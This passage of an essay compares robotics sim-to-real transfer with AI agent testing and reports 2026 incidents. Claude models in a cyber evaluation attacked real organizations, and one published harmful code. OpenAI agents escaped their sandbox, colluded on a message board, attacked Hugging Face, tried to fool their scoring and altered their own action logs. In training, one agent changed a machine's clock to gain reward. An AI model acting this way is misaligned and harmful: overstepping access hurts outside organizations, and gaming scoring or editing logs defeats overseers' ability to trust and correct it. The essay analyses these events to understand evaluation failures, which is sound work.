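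*Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) also reports that adding irrelevant text and distractions during training helps agents keep their performance in unfamiliar domains. Neither result shows how agents perform in live use. In AgentRobustBench, the tool always fails on the first call, unlike real tools, so the drops compare a clean simulator with a messy one and don't predict failure rates in deployment. The explicit analogy with robotics has fewer independent supporters than the number of papers suggests, because Hua Wei of Arizona State University co-wrote AgentRobustBench, Liu and colleagues' proposal and the 2025 survey.

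### Real companies taken for part of a test

Roboticists choose when a policy leaves the simulator, but in the incidents that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, agents under test reached real companies without anyone intending it.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which the company's Claude models had to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of text, a common exercise in security training. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the internet connection was live because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that helped run the tests. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which Claude had broken into the systems of three real organizations.

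The models' beliefs about these systems are inferred from the reasoning they wrote as they worked, which may not fully explain their actions. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional one. In all four runs, it eventually wrote that the company's systems were real, and it continued anyway. In two of them, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

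Claude Mythos 5 published harmful code in a public software library, and 15 real systems ran it. Early on, the model wrote that publishing the code would be a real attack, and "NOT okay," if the internet were real. It then concluded that the scene was staged, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026, which was in fact the correct year. When outside systems began to install the code, the model treated them as scripted characters.

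The third model, an internal research version, also treated a company's system as part of the exercise at first. It later noticed that the system had no connection to the exercise, concluded that its target was real, and stopped.

Anthropic sees a possible trend toward better behavior in newer models but warns that the comparison was not controlled, because each model had a different task and two had only one run each. The company blames the setup more than the models, though it says the lengths Mythos 5 went to were not ideal, whatever the model believed.

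### Agents that knew they were out of bounds

OpenAI's agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. They escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

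Fortune (2026) suggested in July that the agents might not have considered their actions cheating, and quoted a Hugging Face employee who said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things." METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, later studied about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and written reasoning. It found that agents recognized the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined it because they expected the board's research into cheating to be useful and because they tended to help other agents.

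The agents were mistaken about how OpenAI would score them. Within hours, they had found a way to produce answers without doing the tasks, and these answers would have passed because OpenAI was not checking how the agents obtained them. But the agents had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and expected the scoring program to check this, so they spent days looking for ways to fool it. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about the scoring, whereas OpenAI's technical report describes them as looking for solutions to the tasks.

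METR's account also has limits. Its team spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI models, which it describes as often unreliable, to sort through the records. It also had to let OpenAI remove non-public information, though METR says the removals it did not flag were unimportant to its conclusions.

### How far the analogy goes

Robot policies do not ordinarily infer whether they are being tested. Legged robots already infer other hidden facts about their surroundings, such as the weight they carry, and whether a situation is a test or real is formally one more hidden fact. But designers want a robot to walk differently under a load, whereas they want an agent to behave the same way in a test as in deployment. Otherwise, a good test result is weak evidence of how the agent will behave once deployed. Levine's objection to simulated robot data rests on a similar worry.

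OpenAI's agents correctly recognized that they were in a test and directed much of their effort at the scoring. Some also altered the record of their own actions, which a robot's walking policy doesn't do, although a robot's log can still be inaccurate. At least 20% of the agents in METR's records expressed interest in altering this record, and about 7% altered parts of it. As far as METR could tell, these alterations were small trials.

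The Claude models made the opposite mistake, and a more realistic simulation would not have prevented it. Domain randomization works when a policy treats reality as one more variation of the simulator. An agent that may attack simulated computers but not real ones fails if it treats reality this way. As Anthropic points out, security tests often contain realistic details, so a target that looks real may still be simulated. Anthropic suggests telling the agent which systems it may touch. An agent that keeps to this list behaves acceptably even if it is wrong about what is real. But a list would not have been enough to stop OpenAI's agents, which continued after recognizing that the attack was out of scope.

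The analogy is also imperfect because it is harder to decide what to randomize for AI agents. A physics engine comes with masses, friction coefficients and delays, but there is no agreed list of the ways in which customers, companies and laws can vary. Roboticists can reply that their lists are incomplete too, and that they add an effect after it has made a robot fall. AgentRobustBench uses bug reports in the same way, and its result with failing tools suggests that training can help with faults missing from the list. In another of its experiments, training without misleading descriptions improved accuracy on them modestly, from 18.8% to 23.0%, compared with 30.3% when a training set of the same size included them.

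Random noise is also a weaker substitute for missing knowledge when training AI agents than when training robots. Random torques can stand in for some unmodeled effects on a robot, but random text does not resemble an impatient customer's messages. Organizations also respond to an agent's actions, as Hugging Face did when it locked the agents out.

A wrong objective is a harder case because even a perfect simulator would reproduce it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the agents' actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks," and the technical report traces part of the problem to rewards during training. In one training task, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time on it, but the interface offered no way to set the time. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time and received a reward. Such behavior became more common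 during a training run that contributed to the main model in the attack. If an agent cheats equally often in training and in use, there is no performance gap between the two.

Liu and colleagues' scheme covers this problem, since it counts the reward as one of the four gaps. Robots have the same problem, as when the simulated TRON 1 walked on its knees. But fixing it requires changing the reward, and making the environment more realistic won't solve it.

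Faults in the environment also contributed. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved, and some of those are probably impossible. These 198 tasks make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Persistence, which had helped the small model in AgentRobustBench recover from tool errors, led OpenAI's agents to look for a way around the rules when a task had no legitimate solution.

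OpenAI also argues that the message board took the models outside their usual training conditions, which would make the incident partly a transfer failure. But it also reports that agents had occasionally improvised such channels during training and that training had reinforced the habit. In a new version of the test, the software and instructions that OpenAI uses in its products could reduce attacks on outside infrastructure more than 100-fold, so the model's immediate surroundings evidently matter a lot. OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary and does not give the underlying rates. ExploitGym had launched tens of thousands of agents, and without those rates nobody can tell how many attacks would remain after a hundredfold reduction.
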